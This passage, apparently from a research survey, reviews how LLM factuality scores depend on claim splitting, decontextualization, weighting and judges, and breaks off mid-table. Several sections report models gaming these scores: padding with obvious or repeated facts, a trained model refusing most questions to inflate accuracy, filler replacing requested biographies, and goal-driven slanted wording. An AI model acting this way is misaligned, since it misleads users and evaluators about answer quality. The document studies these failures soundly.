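Wanner and colleagues argue that the best splitting method gives the most reliable estimate of a text's factual precision, and they prefer R-ND because it has the highest DecompScore. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since a sub-claim that the splitter invented is not evidence about the model that wrote the text. But DecompScore also rewards repetition. R-ND and the FActScore prompt both score nine on the Nash sentence, although Wanner and colleagues criticise the FActScore split for its overlapping items. They also did not compare any of the scores with human verdicts on the biographies. R-ND and the WiCE prompt have the highest and lowest DecompScores, yet both give an average FActScore of 33.0%.

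Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, compared five splitting methods against known answers. They built test claims from sub-claims that human annotators had labelled for FActScore, and used a small judge, Llama 3 8B, to check the pieces. R-ND had the lowest accuracy in 10 of 18 conditions. However, their rule accepts a claim only if every piece passes, which works against any method that makes many pieces. The result therefore counts against using R-ND with an all-or-nothing rule, but it doesn't show that R-ND gives a worse percentage score.

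### Putting the context back

Splitting strips details from a claim, and decontextualization puts them back so that the judge can check each piece. But each added detail could also be false. In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) studied this conflict using the same 6,000 biographies and the R-ND method. They varied whether decontextualization came before or after splitting. They also tried a new checking method, DnDScore, in which the judge sees a sub-claim and its context separately and decides only whether the sub-claim is true.

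| What the judge checks | Context shown separately | Sub-claims per biography | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sub-claim | None | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Sub-claim rewritten after splitting | None | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Sub-claim from a sentence rewritten before splitting | None | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| Plain sub-claim | Original sentence | 43.5 | 41.5% |
| Plain sub-claim | Rewritten sub-claim | 43.5 | 46.4% |
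| Sub-claim from a sentence rewritten before splitting | Rewritten sentence | 45.5 | 61.5% |

These differences are far larger than those between the prompts in the earlier study. The first two rows have the same number of sub-claims, so the 13-point rise comes entirely from the rewriting. Some of the rise comes from correcting real mistakes. For example, the judge rejected the sub-claim that "she" had appeared in several television series but accepted it once the rewriting named Susan Sarandon. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. It was true that the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began a wrestling career, but the rewritten sub-claim gave him another wrestler's real name, and the judge rejected the whole statement. DnDScore got this case right because the wrong name was only context.

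When context changed a verdict, it nearly always did so in the model's favour. In a version that splits and rewrites in a single step, showing the judge the context changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. This pattern could arise because the context clarified pronouns, or because the judge treated the context, which the tested model wrote, as evidence. Without human verdicts on the same sub-claims, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise from 33.0% to 61.5% came from correcting wrong verdicts and how much from judging more leniently. Repeated sub-claims explain little of the rise, since filtering them out lowered the highest average only to 59.2%.

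Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze describe the ranking of the 12 models as consistent across methods, which is nearly true, but the last row's setting, which had the highest scores, is an exception. ChatGPT came second to GPT-4 when the judge saw plain sub-claims, but fourth in this setting, behind GPT-4, Alpaca 65B and InstructGPT. GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 65B also shrank from 7.1 points to 0.4. A careful grader might choose this setting, unlike PredPatt, so it is better evidence that a defensible method can change which models look best. However, the models that moved had similar scores, and the weakest three stayed at the bottom.

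### Leaving out what nobody could check

Some sentences lose their meaning when a grader splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that Congress should impeach only for clear and serious misconduct, not political disagreements. A grader might split this into three claims: Johnson was impeached, the impeachment set a precedent, and impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct. The first is true and easy to confirm, the second leaves out what the precedent was, and the third is an opinion. None of the three includes the historical claim that the impeachment led people to adopt this principle.

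Their method, VeriScore, therefore extracts claims that each describe a single event or state, rather than the smallest possible pieces. Each claim includes the details of time, place or relation that a reader needs to identify the event or state, and a reliable outside source must be able to confirm or refute it. VeriScore leaves out opinions, advice, hypothetical cases and personal experiences. To resolve pronouns, the model that extracts the claims sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it. The drawback of keeping claims whole is that a search engine is less likely to find a page that confirms or refutes a long, complicated claim.

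The rule for which claims to leave out can change a score considerably. Song and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains to a young child why beetroot is red. SAFE extracts six claims from it, including that the pigment betacyanin is "like a superhero cape" and that it is a "special helper". VeriScore extracts only the other four, one of which, that betacyanins are a type of anthocyanin, is false. If a judge marks the two figures of speech as unsupported, the answer scores 3/6 (50%) with SAFE's list and 3/4 (75%) with VeriScore's. An answer in plainer language would score the same with both, so a model loses points for its style when SAFE's list is used.

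Three annotators compared the lists of claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The instructions asked them to pick the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for. Their preference therefore shows that the method does what its designers intended, but not whether its scores are closer to the truth or whether models would rank differently if a grader switched from SAFE to VeriScore.

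Claimify, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson propose, also leaves out ambiguous sentences unless the context supports one reading with high confidence. Suppose the ferry answer had said, "The council cut fares and services at Aldery and Senn Bridge". The council may have cut both at both places, or fares at one and services at the other. A grader who guesses wrongly may blame the model for a claim it never made. Leaving the sentence out avoids this error, but a grader then checks fewer sentences from a vague model than from a clear one.

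Metropolitansky and Larson also measure whether an extraction method misses anything within a sentence, which they call element-level coverage. One sentence in the ferry answer gives the loss in 1972, the date of the last crossing and the number of people on board. A grader who extracts only the first two has covered the sentence but missed the number of people. The measure also checks whether the method leaves out elements nobody could verify. All the answers in their dataset came from Microsoft Copilot, so the comparison could not show whether the choice of extraction method changes the ranking of models.

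### When splitting helps the judge

Graders split texts partly because short claims should be easier to judge. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decomposition Dilemmas* by comparing texts split with the FActScore, WiCE and VeriScore prompts against unsplit texts. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and two models trained specifically to check text against evidence, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Each judge scored every sub-claim from 0 to 1, and a text passed if the harmonic mean of its scores was above 0.5. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores about 50%.

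On single sentences from Wikipedia, splitting with the FActScore prompt raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered MiniCheck's, a much better judge, from 80.0% to 71.1%. On longer ChatGPT answers, the same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%, while the VeriScore prompt, which made fewer pieces, raised it to 67.3%. In general, splitting helped weak judges and hurt strong ones. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the judge of that name, reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised judges. It advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy, because splitting each claim into two to four facts requires two to four times as many checks.

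Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(whole) be the judge's accuracy on the unsplit text and A(part) its accuracy on the simpler pieces. Searching for evidence on the whole text introduces errors at a rate e. Splitting it and searching for each piece introduces errors at a combined rate E, which grows with the number of pieces. The change in accuracy is

A(part) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e).

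Suppose that e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak judge that is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of pieces gains 11 points from splitting. A strong judge that is right about 88% of whole texts and 92% of pieces loses about 5 points. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E, so the formula describes the trade-off but doesn't predict when splitting starts to hurt. They did find the expected pattern when they varied the length of the text and the number of pieces. For texts made from a single claim, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts made from five claims, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three pieces, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

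Splitting can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. Hu and colleagues tested 396 answers from Bing Chat, now Microsoft Copilot, and published each judge's precision and recall, from which one can work out how many answers that judge passed. According to the human labels, 53% of the answers should have passed.

| Judge | No splitting | WiCE (18 pieces on average) | VeriScore (23) | FActScore (58) |
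|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 58% | 47% | 17% |
| MiniCheck | 21% | 36% | 68% | 86% |
| AlignScore | 0.3% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Finer splitting made GPT-4o-mini reject most of the answers and MiniCheck accept most of them. Balanced accuracy stayed between about 50% and 57%, so all the judges were close to guessing. Combining scores with a harmonic mean may explain part of the difference, because that mean is very sensitive to low values. If 57 pieces score 1 and one scores 0.01, the mean is 0.37 and the answer fails. A judge that gives extreme scores will therefore reject long lists, while one that gives moderate scores may accept them. MiniCheck may also have found support more easily for small pieces than for a whole answer at once.

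Bing Chat wrote all of these answers, so the experiment does not directly measure how models rank against each other. But it does show that comparing Bing Chat's pass rate under one combination with another model's under a different one would be unsafe. Among the judges, GPT-4o-mini had the highest balanced accuracy without splitting and AlignScore the lowest. Splitting with the FActScore prompt reversed that order, although the gaps were small.

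Hu and colleagues also looked for mistakes that splitting introduces. The VeriScore prompt more often left out context, and the FActScore prompt more often broke simple facts into too many pieces. In one example, a sentence falsely claimed that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The splitter turned it into four statements that they had *not* done so. All four are true, so a grader who checked only those statements would give the false sentence full marks.

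Splitting too little can also make grading lenient. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the splitter leaves a multi-part claim whole and the judge accepts it on evidence for only some of its parts.

### Fitting the split to the judge

If the best degree of splitting depends on the judge, a grader could split the text to suit the judge. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method called dynamic decomposition. They first measured how confident different judges were about claims of different sizes. They defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities a judge gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact. A version of the older T5 model, trained on FActScore data, was most confident about claims with four.

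They then trained a small network to decide, for each piece, whether to divide it again, a method called dynamic decomposition. The network is rewarded when the judge is more confident about the new pieces than it was about the old one. On claims from Perplexity AI that contained two or four facts, its accuracy averaged 12 percentage points higher than that of other splitting methods. On claims from ChatGPT, the judge's confidence rose but accuracy did not. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, dynamic decomposition was 8 to 30 percentage points less accurate than the FActScore prompt under all three ways of instructing the judge.

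Lu and colleagues attribute this to a weak judge facing harder claims. Confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 in their data, but a method that selects for confidence will also select cases where the judge is confident and wrong. A human grader who keeps adjusting the split until the verdicts look clear runs the same risk. The experiment measured the judge's accuracy on individual claims and did not rank the systems that wrote them.

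*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on complex rumours from Twitter. Annotators had labelled each rumour's sub-claims and marked the sentences in news articles that settled them. The model's F1 score was 0.56 on the unsplit rumours. It rose to 0.63 when the researchers supplied the sub-claims with the matching evidence and correct labels. With the evidence but no labels, it was 0.55, slightly worse than without splitting.

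Supplying correct labels gives away much of the answer, so a real grader could not expect to reach 0.63. Using its own labels, the model scored 0.60 when each sub-claim came with matched evidence, but only 0.43 when each came with all the evidence for the whole rumour. Akhter and colleagues also tried splitting without labels or matched evidence on two other datasets. F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on the one covering many subjects and barely changed on the one about COVID-19. This work is a follow-up to *Decomposition Dilemmas* rather than a replication, since it uses different texts and a different judge. Qwen3-14B is also much weaker than the best models of 2026. If the earlier pattern holds, those models should gain less from splitting, but none of these experiments tested them.

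## Answers that score well while saying little or misleading

Even when the scoring rule is fixed, a writer can raise an answer's score, most simply by padding it. Adding f true sub-claims changes the answer's factual precision from S/T to (S + f) / (T + f). The ferry answer starts at 12/20, so twenty additions such as "the ferry floated" would raise it from 60% to 80% without correcting any of its five errors.

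### Obvious and repeated facts

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily a language model can score well while saying little. An ordinary request for a biography of the footballer Adil Rami produced a text about his position, his clubs and his charity work, with a factual precision of 81.5%. A second prompt asked for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about him, repeated in different words. The resulting text described Rami as a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league, and it scored 100%.

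They then trained two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much smaller GPT-2 from 2019, to write like this in response to an ordinary request for a biography. One style of training text consisted of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as that a person "has done something" or "won't live forever". The other consisted of one easy fact, such as a nationality, restated about twenty times.

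| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

The last column shows the effect of Core, the proposed remedy. Without Core, GPT-2's obvious facts scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce one correct fact about a person before repeating it can help. Other scoring methods also favored obvious facts. With R-ND splitting, Mistral's obvious facts scored 75.9% and its ordinary biographies 53.9%. With SAFE, the scores were 84.8% and 61.7%.

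Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took the supported sub-claims from ordinary biographies, made about half of them false and merged the results into new summaries. These summaries scored 47.7%, while the original biographies scored 54.0%. Adding six sentences of obvious facts raised the summaries' score to 54.2%, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%. When the added sentences repeated facts instead, it took eight to raise the score above that of the originals.

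Researchers designed all these texts to exploit the score, so the results don't show that ordinary models pad their answers. However, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found filler claims in the output of a model trained to raise a factuality score.

### How Core decides what counts

Core works between splitting and checking, and it can follow any splitting method. It selects sub-claims in four steps.

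1. A small language model checks whether each sub-claim follows from the sentence it came from. The grader sets the minimum share of selected sub-claims that must pass. At 100%, Core discards every sub-claim that fails.
2. The same model compares the sub-claims in pairs. If one follows from the other, Core can keep only one of them. "Rami plays football" follows from "Rami is a professional football player", so the two cannot both count.
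3. Each sub-claim c gets a weight, w = −log P(c | H), where H is a list of near-certain background statements. For biographies, the list includes "is a person", "breathes" and "exists". A claim that is certain given the list has a weight of 0, and more surprising claims have higher weights.
4. An integer-programming solver, which searches for the best combination of yes-or-no choices, finds the set with the highest total weight that obeys the first two rules. Sub-claims that follow directly from a background statement get a weight just below zero, so the solver leaves them out.

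The judge then checks only the selected sub-claims, and precision is the share it finds supported. The weights affect which sub-claims Core selects, but every selected one counts equally in the precision score.

Jiang and colleagues show why the weights matter with the example of a coin that has landed heads and an answer that hedges by claiming both heads and tails. A splitter might produce three sub-claims: the coin landed heads, it landed tails, and it landed heads and tails. They give the ordinary score as 50%, which is right for the two single claims, though counting all three would give 33%. Because the combined claim implies each single one, Core can keep either the combined claim or the two single ones. The single claims each have a probability of 1/2 and weigh about 0.69, for a total of 1.39. The combined claim is practically impossible, but even a probability of 1 in 100 would give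 it a weight of 4.61. Core therefore keeps the heavier combined claim, which is false, and the score is 0. With equal weights, Core would have kept the two single claims, and the score would have stayed at 50%.

In general, Core prefers a combined claim to its two parts when

P(combined) < P(part 1) × P(part 2).

This stops a model from earning credit by listing every possible answer to a question it cannot answer.

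It is not always easy to decide whether one claim follows from another. In another example, a short text describes Rami as a professional football player, a squad member and a centre-forward. Only the last is false, since Rami is a defender. The splitter produces nine sub-claims, eight of them true, for a precision of about 90%. Core keeps four: Rami is a professional, is a football player, belongs to a football squad and is a centre-forward. This lowers the score to 75%. But every centre-forward is a football player, so a stricter judge would not keep both claims. Dropping "is a football player" would lower the score to 67%.

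Core penalises padding. Adding ten obvious sentences raised the doctored summaries' Core score only from 41.0% to 42.2%, well below the 49.6% Core gave the originals. On medical questions scored with SAFE, Core cut the score for Mistral's obvious facts from 83.6% to 4.2%, but it also cut the score for ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues did not compare Core's scores with human verdicts, which they consider hard to obtain reliably, so it is unclear whether 83.4% or 71.3% better describes the ordinary answers.

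### Who chooses the weights

Jiang and colleagues say the weights should reflect what the user of the score needs. A grader can write the background statements by hand or ask a language model for them, and either way the list becomes part of the scoring rule. The list Jiang and colleagues use for biographies includes "is famous" and "is a star". Core leaves out any sub-claim that follows from the list, even if it is false, so a model would not lose points for wrongly calling an obscure person famous.

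The weights also measure how surprising a claim is rather than how relevant it is. No near-certain statement about ferries implies that the hull was green, so Core would keep that sub-claim. An optional relevance check can remove it, but the check applies to whole sentences. The first sentence of the ferry answer contains three sub-claims, about the steel boat, the green hull and the River Senn. If the judge considers that sentence irrelevant, all three lose their weight and the answer scores 9/17, or 53%, instead of 60%. A grader who wrote the background list or the relevance prompt after reading the answers could remove inconvenient claims while appearing to follow a purely mathematical procedure.

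A simpler remedy, which leaves fewer choices to make, is to count repeated facts once. *TriQua* (2026) does this and reports that it brings the score's denominator closer to human annotations on 157 ChatGPT biographies. Merging repeats also helps when the splitter causes the repetition. Song and colleagues cite four overlapping sub-claims that SAFE extracted about Longwood House: it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If the last is true, the other three are too, so the answer gets credit for it four times.

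### What F1@K prevents

F1@K combines precision with recall so that a model can't score well with a single safe statement. With K = 16, an answer that makes one true claim has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/16, so its F1@K is 0.12. If the answer repeats that claim sixteen times and the splitter lists every copy, F1@K rises to 1. The formula counts each supported sub-claim, including duplicates, so it works as intended only for answers that don't repeat facts.

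Padding can raise a score more under F1@K than under precision alone. Adding four obvious facts to the ferry answer would raise its precision from 0.60 to 0.67 and its F1@K from 0.67 to 0.80, because the answer would then have the sixteen supported sub-claims needed for full recall.

Majithia and colleagues adopted F1@K partly to stop models from inflating their scores by repeating one correct fact. But their LLM judge compares each claim with the whole list of expected facts, so K copies of one correct fact would still earn full marks unless another step removes duplicates. A recall measure that counts how many of the expected facts the answer covers would avoid this problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall this way, using reference facts extracted from documents retrieved for the question.

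### True statements in a misleading order

An answer can mislead even if it has no padding and all its sub-claims are true. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants.

Suppose the ferry answer had been: "A road bridge opened. The council refused to pay for a new engine. Passenger numbers fell by half." All three sentences are true, but the council refused in 1968 and the bridge opened in 1971. A reader would probably conclude that the council gave up on the ferry because of the bridge. Factual precision is 3/3 regardless of the order of the sentences.

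*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether automated judges detect when true events are reordered to mislead. It started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary works. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model was then told to write a new narrative one event at a time, as if each event happened after the previous ones. In one original summary, Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy later goes out with John. In the reordered version, Amy's outing with John seems to provoke the violence.

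Each summary has four reordered versions, ranging from the easiest, with 80–90% of event pairs in the wrong order, to the hardest, with 5–15%. In the three-sentence ferry text, two of the three pairs (67%) are in the wrong order. Human reviewers checked 200 reordered narratives and found that nearly all read smoothly and had a different meaning, with the events themselves unchanged.

The table shows the probability, in per cent, that a judge scores a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen reordered one, which would be 50 if the judge were guessing.

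| Judge | Easiest | Hardest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected of a method that checks each fact alone. GPT-4o-mini, the model it used as its judge, did nearly 14 points better when it read the whole text.

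DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, separates events from descriptive facts and checks the order of the events as well as their truth:

DoveScore = α · E · O + (1 − α) · D.

E and D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, α is the share of facts that are events, and O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The three-sentence ferry text contains only events, all of them true, so its DoveScore is 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%. On MontageLie, DoveScore did more than 8 points better than every other method that checks claims separately. But it was only one point better than asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text, and slightly worse on the hardest versions. The judges in this experiment are weak by the standards of late 2026, so current models may detect more of the reordering.

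Splitting an answer into separate claims can preserve a presupposition, because the presupposition sits in a single sentence. It can also preserve an implied claim that a list is complete, but to test that claim a grader has to search the evidence for items missing from the answer. Splitting is most likely to lose suggested causes, because they often depend on links between sentences.

Translating a text into formal logic may not preserve these links either. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence about John and Marilyn's fight and break-up. If John had decided to leave before the fight, the sentence is compatible with the facts but misleading. In standard logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so a program that verifies each part and joins them with "and" cannot represent which came first or whether one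 caused the other.

### Emphasis and omission

MontageLie shows that judges can miss a misleading text, but doesn't measure how often models write one. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) come closer to measuring this. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance, and gave models three favourable and three adverse facts about the option. One prompt asked for a neutral summary. Another gave the model a role with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to join the plan. Neither prompt told the model to mislead.

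The goal barely affected which facts the models included. Across 12 model configurations, the share of adverse facts included in the summaries fell from 99.6% to 98.5%, and the share of favourable ones from 99.3% to 98.9%. The goal had more effect on presentation. Favourable facts moved ahead of adverse ones in all 12 configurations, significantly in 11 of them, and the wording became significantly more favourable to the goal in all 12. In one summary of the insurance plan, an annual maximum cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a rule against paying for care outside the plan's network except in emergencies became an "emergency safety net". A grader who checked each claim would probably accept both. The grader could catch another claim in the same summary, that the rule kept premiums low, because it was not among the supplied facts.

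Measuring slant again leaves room for the grader's discretion. Giannouris and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to judge the wording, and its judgments agreed with a manual check in 79 of 100 cases. For summaries written by Qwen3-8B, the estimated shift in wording was 0.185 with Qwen3-8B as the judge and 0.294 with Llama 3.1 70B, on a scale where each passage scores between −1 and 1. The shift was in the same direction with both judges, but its estimated size depended heavily on which one was used.

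Human readers partly agreed with the distortion scores. Two annotators compared the neutral and goal-driven summaries in 50 pairs without knowing which was which. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgements on the 25 highest-scoring pairs, and in 14% on the 25 lowest. Higher scores therefore correspond to more misleading text, but readers did not object to every summary the benchmark rated as heavily slanted.

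Omission may be a more common problem than reordering, at least in news. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies headlines and previews that mislead by leaving things out, and reports that missing background was by far the most common cause. False impressions of cause or timing were much rarer. What a writer omits can matter more than how much. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined which facts from news articles remained after discussions among several language models, and found that losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence could make the other facts misleading even when many of them remained.

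Recall against a reference list can reveal such omissions, which precision and F1@K do not reliably detect. The ferry answer leaves out the collapse of the landing stage, so it covers two of the three causes on a reference list and has a recall of 67%. If the grader gives the collapse as much weight as the engine and the bridge combined, recall falls to 50%. If the grader builds the list from documents that never mention the landing stage, recall is 100%.

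## A 2026 reproduction of factuality training and its scoring

Developers use factuality scores to train models as well as to grade them. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If padding or refusing raises the score, the model can learn to pad or refuse. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published by Amatya, Setty and colleagues in October 2026, rebuilt five training methods whose developers had reported success. None reproduced in full. The researchers then applied all five to one base model and scored the results the same way. Apart from one apparent gain that was an artefact and one small real gain, no method did significantly better than the base model.

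### What the five methods reported

FLAME and FactAlign train models on answers collected in advance. FLAME ranks answers by factual precision and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. FactAlign uses SAFE to label whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable.

The other three use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and receives a numerical reward for each. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct short answers and factual reasoning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) rewards long answers mainly for precision. Amatya and colleagues call this method FactGRPO. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, adds that estimate to the prompt and adjusts the reward to match.

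Amatya and colleagues first tried each method in its original setting.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, gain over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | Helpfulness, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100, change after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy, released model | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
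| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH | Precision, gain from reinforcement learning | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

Some of these failures matter more than others. The FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, so its small gain is weak evidence about full training. The FactAlign retraining left out a set of general-domain data, and the original researchers had also seen a slight loss without it. The model those researchers released beat its base model by 2.7 points. For FLAME, Amatya and colleagues had to replace reward models that its developers never released.

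Differences between papers and their published code also made reproduction harder. The KnowRL code sets a learning rate ten times the one in the paper, and every run at that rate ended with the model refusing nearly all questions. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about such discrepancies, but only the FAITH team replied before publication. That team supplied training data for FAITH's last stage, which looks up documents to correct the answer, but it had lost the matching configuration, so the reproduction omits that stage.

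### A higher score with fewer correct answers

KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, did reproduce. But Ren and colleagues calculated accuracy only over the questions the model attempted. Amatya and colleagues gave 500 of the questions to both the original model and the released KnowRL model.

| | Original model | KnowRL model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Attempted | 449 | 35 |
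| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Accuracy on all 500 questions | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The score nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. With so few attempts, the score is also very unstable, since one fewer correct answer would have cut it to 2.9%.

The reward explains why a weak model might learn to refuse. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the model is right with probability p, an attempt earns on average

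2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is more than 1 only when p is above 2/3. KnowRL also gives credit for factual reasoning behind a wrong answer, but this can raise the −1 to 0 at most, and then p must still be above 1/2. A model that gets about 2% of its attempts right does much better by refusing.

Ren and colleagues stated their rule openly, and nothing in either paper suggests that they chose it for its effect. A later version of *KnowRL* lists refusals and wrong answers separately. Averaged over five runs, the same kind of model refused 34.3% of SimpleQA questions before training and 48.9% after, while its wrong answers fell from 62.5% to 48.3%. That leaves 3.2% correct before training and 2.8% after. These figures don't show that the model knew more after training, though declining to answer may well be more honest than guessing.

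### What the FactGRPO reward pays for

Chen and colleagues give a badly formatted answer a reward of −1. Any other answer earns

r = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W.

S and T are the numbers of supported and total claims that VeriScore finds. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1 for their main model, so only precision and the judge's preference affect the score.

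The first term rewards every supported claim, on any subject. The ferry answer would score 12/21, or 0.57, and adding twenty filler claims would raise that to 32/41, or 0.78. The padding might lose the judge's preference, but that would lower the total by only 0.1, so the padded answer would still score at least 0.11 higher.

Chen and colleagues saw this in an early experiment. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They added the third term, for relevance, to discourage such answers, and their tests suggest that it helped. Training on precision alone raised precision from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. With the relevance term, precision was 68.1% and the judge preferred the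 trained model's answers 54.4% of the time. Adding a small reward for detail instead produced the highest precision, 74.5%, but the judge preferred those answers least often, 36.9% of the time.

Amatya and colleagues left the term out of their first run and then repeated the training with it. Adding it made no measurable difference to the scores, though the reproduction used only a tenth of the original training, which may be too little for the term to matter. The first run produced the clearest examples of drift. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model said that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, close to the maximum.

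It is less clear whether the training made filler more common. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, but the share was as high as 46% for the other methods that wrote long answers. They counted an average of 1.4 such claims per biography for the untrained model and 1.1 for the FactGRPO model. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for information, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4, respectively. The reward clearly favors filler, but this short training run is weak evidence that a model learns to exploit it.

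### Five methods on one base model

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with each method. They asked for 495 biographies and answers to 253 Alpaca-Fact prompts, and scored both with VeriScore. GPT-4o graded the answers to two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. The table gives percentages for precision, with and without a filter that removes irrelevant claims, and for accuracy on TruthfulQA.

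| Model | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | Alpaca-Fact | Alpaca-Fact, filtered | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 37.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 17.0 |

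FAITH's filtered precision on biographies is significantly higher than the untrained model's, but this is an artefact of its very short biographies, which average three words and 0.4 supported claims. The other significant gain is in FactGRPO's filtered F1@K on biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342.

KnowRL's precision on biographies fell significantly. KnowRL also made the most claims per biography, 29.8 compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers are less precise mainly because models run out of facts they have learned, which may partly explain the drop.

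FAITH's place in this comparison is debatable. Amatya and colleagues include it because its developers, Dong and colleagues, present it as a general method for making models more factual. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers to factual questions, and they trained and tested on such questions. The three-word biographies show that the method doesn't carry over to long answers, but they don't show that it fails at its own task. The drop on TruthfulQA is harder to excuse because its questions are short.

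The methods may still work under better conditions than the benchmark's. It covers one 8-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Amatya and colleagues used smaller training budgets than the original teams, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They also trained each method only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Another group reported in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) that similar training with reinforcement learning cut hallucination in Qwen3-4B's long answers by 29.1% with VeriScore as the reward and by 43.0% with a simple pass-or-fail reward. But those figures come from the method's developers, as did the original figures for the other five methods.

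### Scoring decisions compared with training methods

Amatya and colleagues also varied the scoring while keeping the answers fixed.

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
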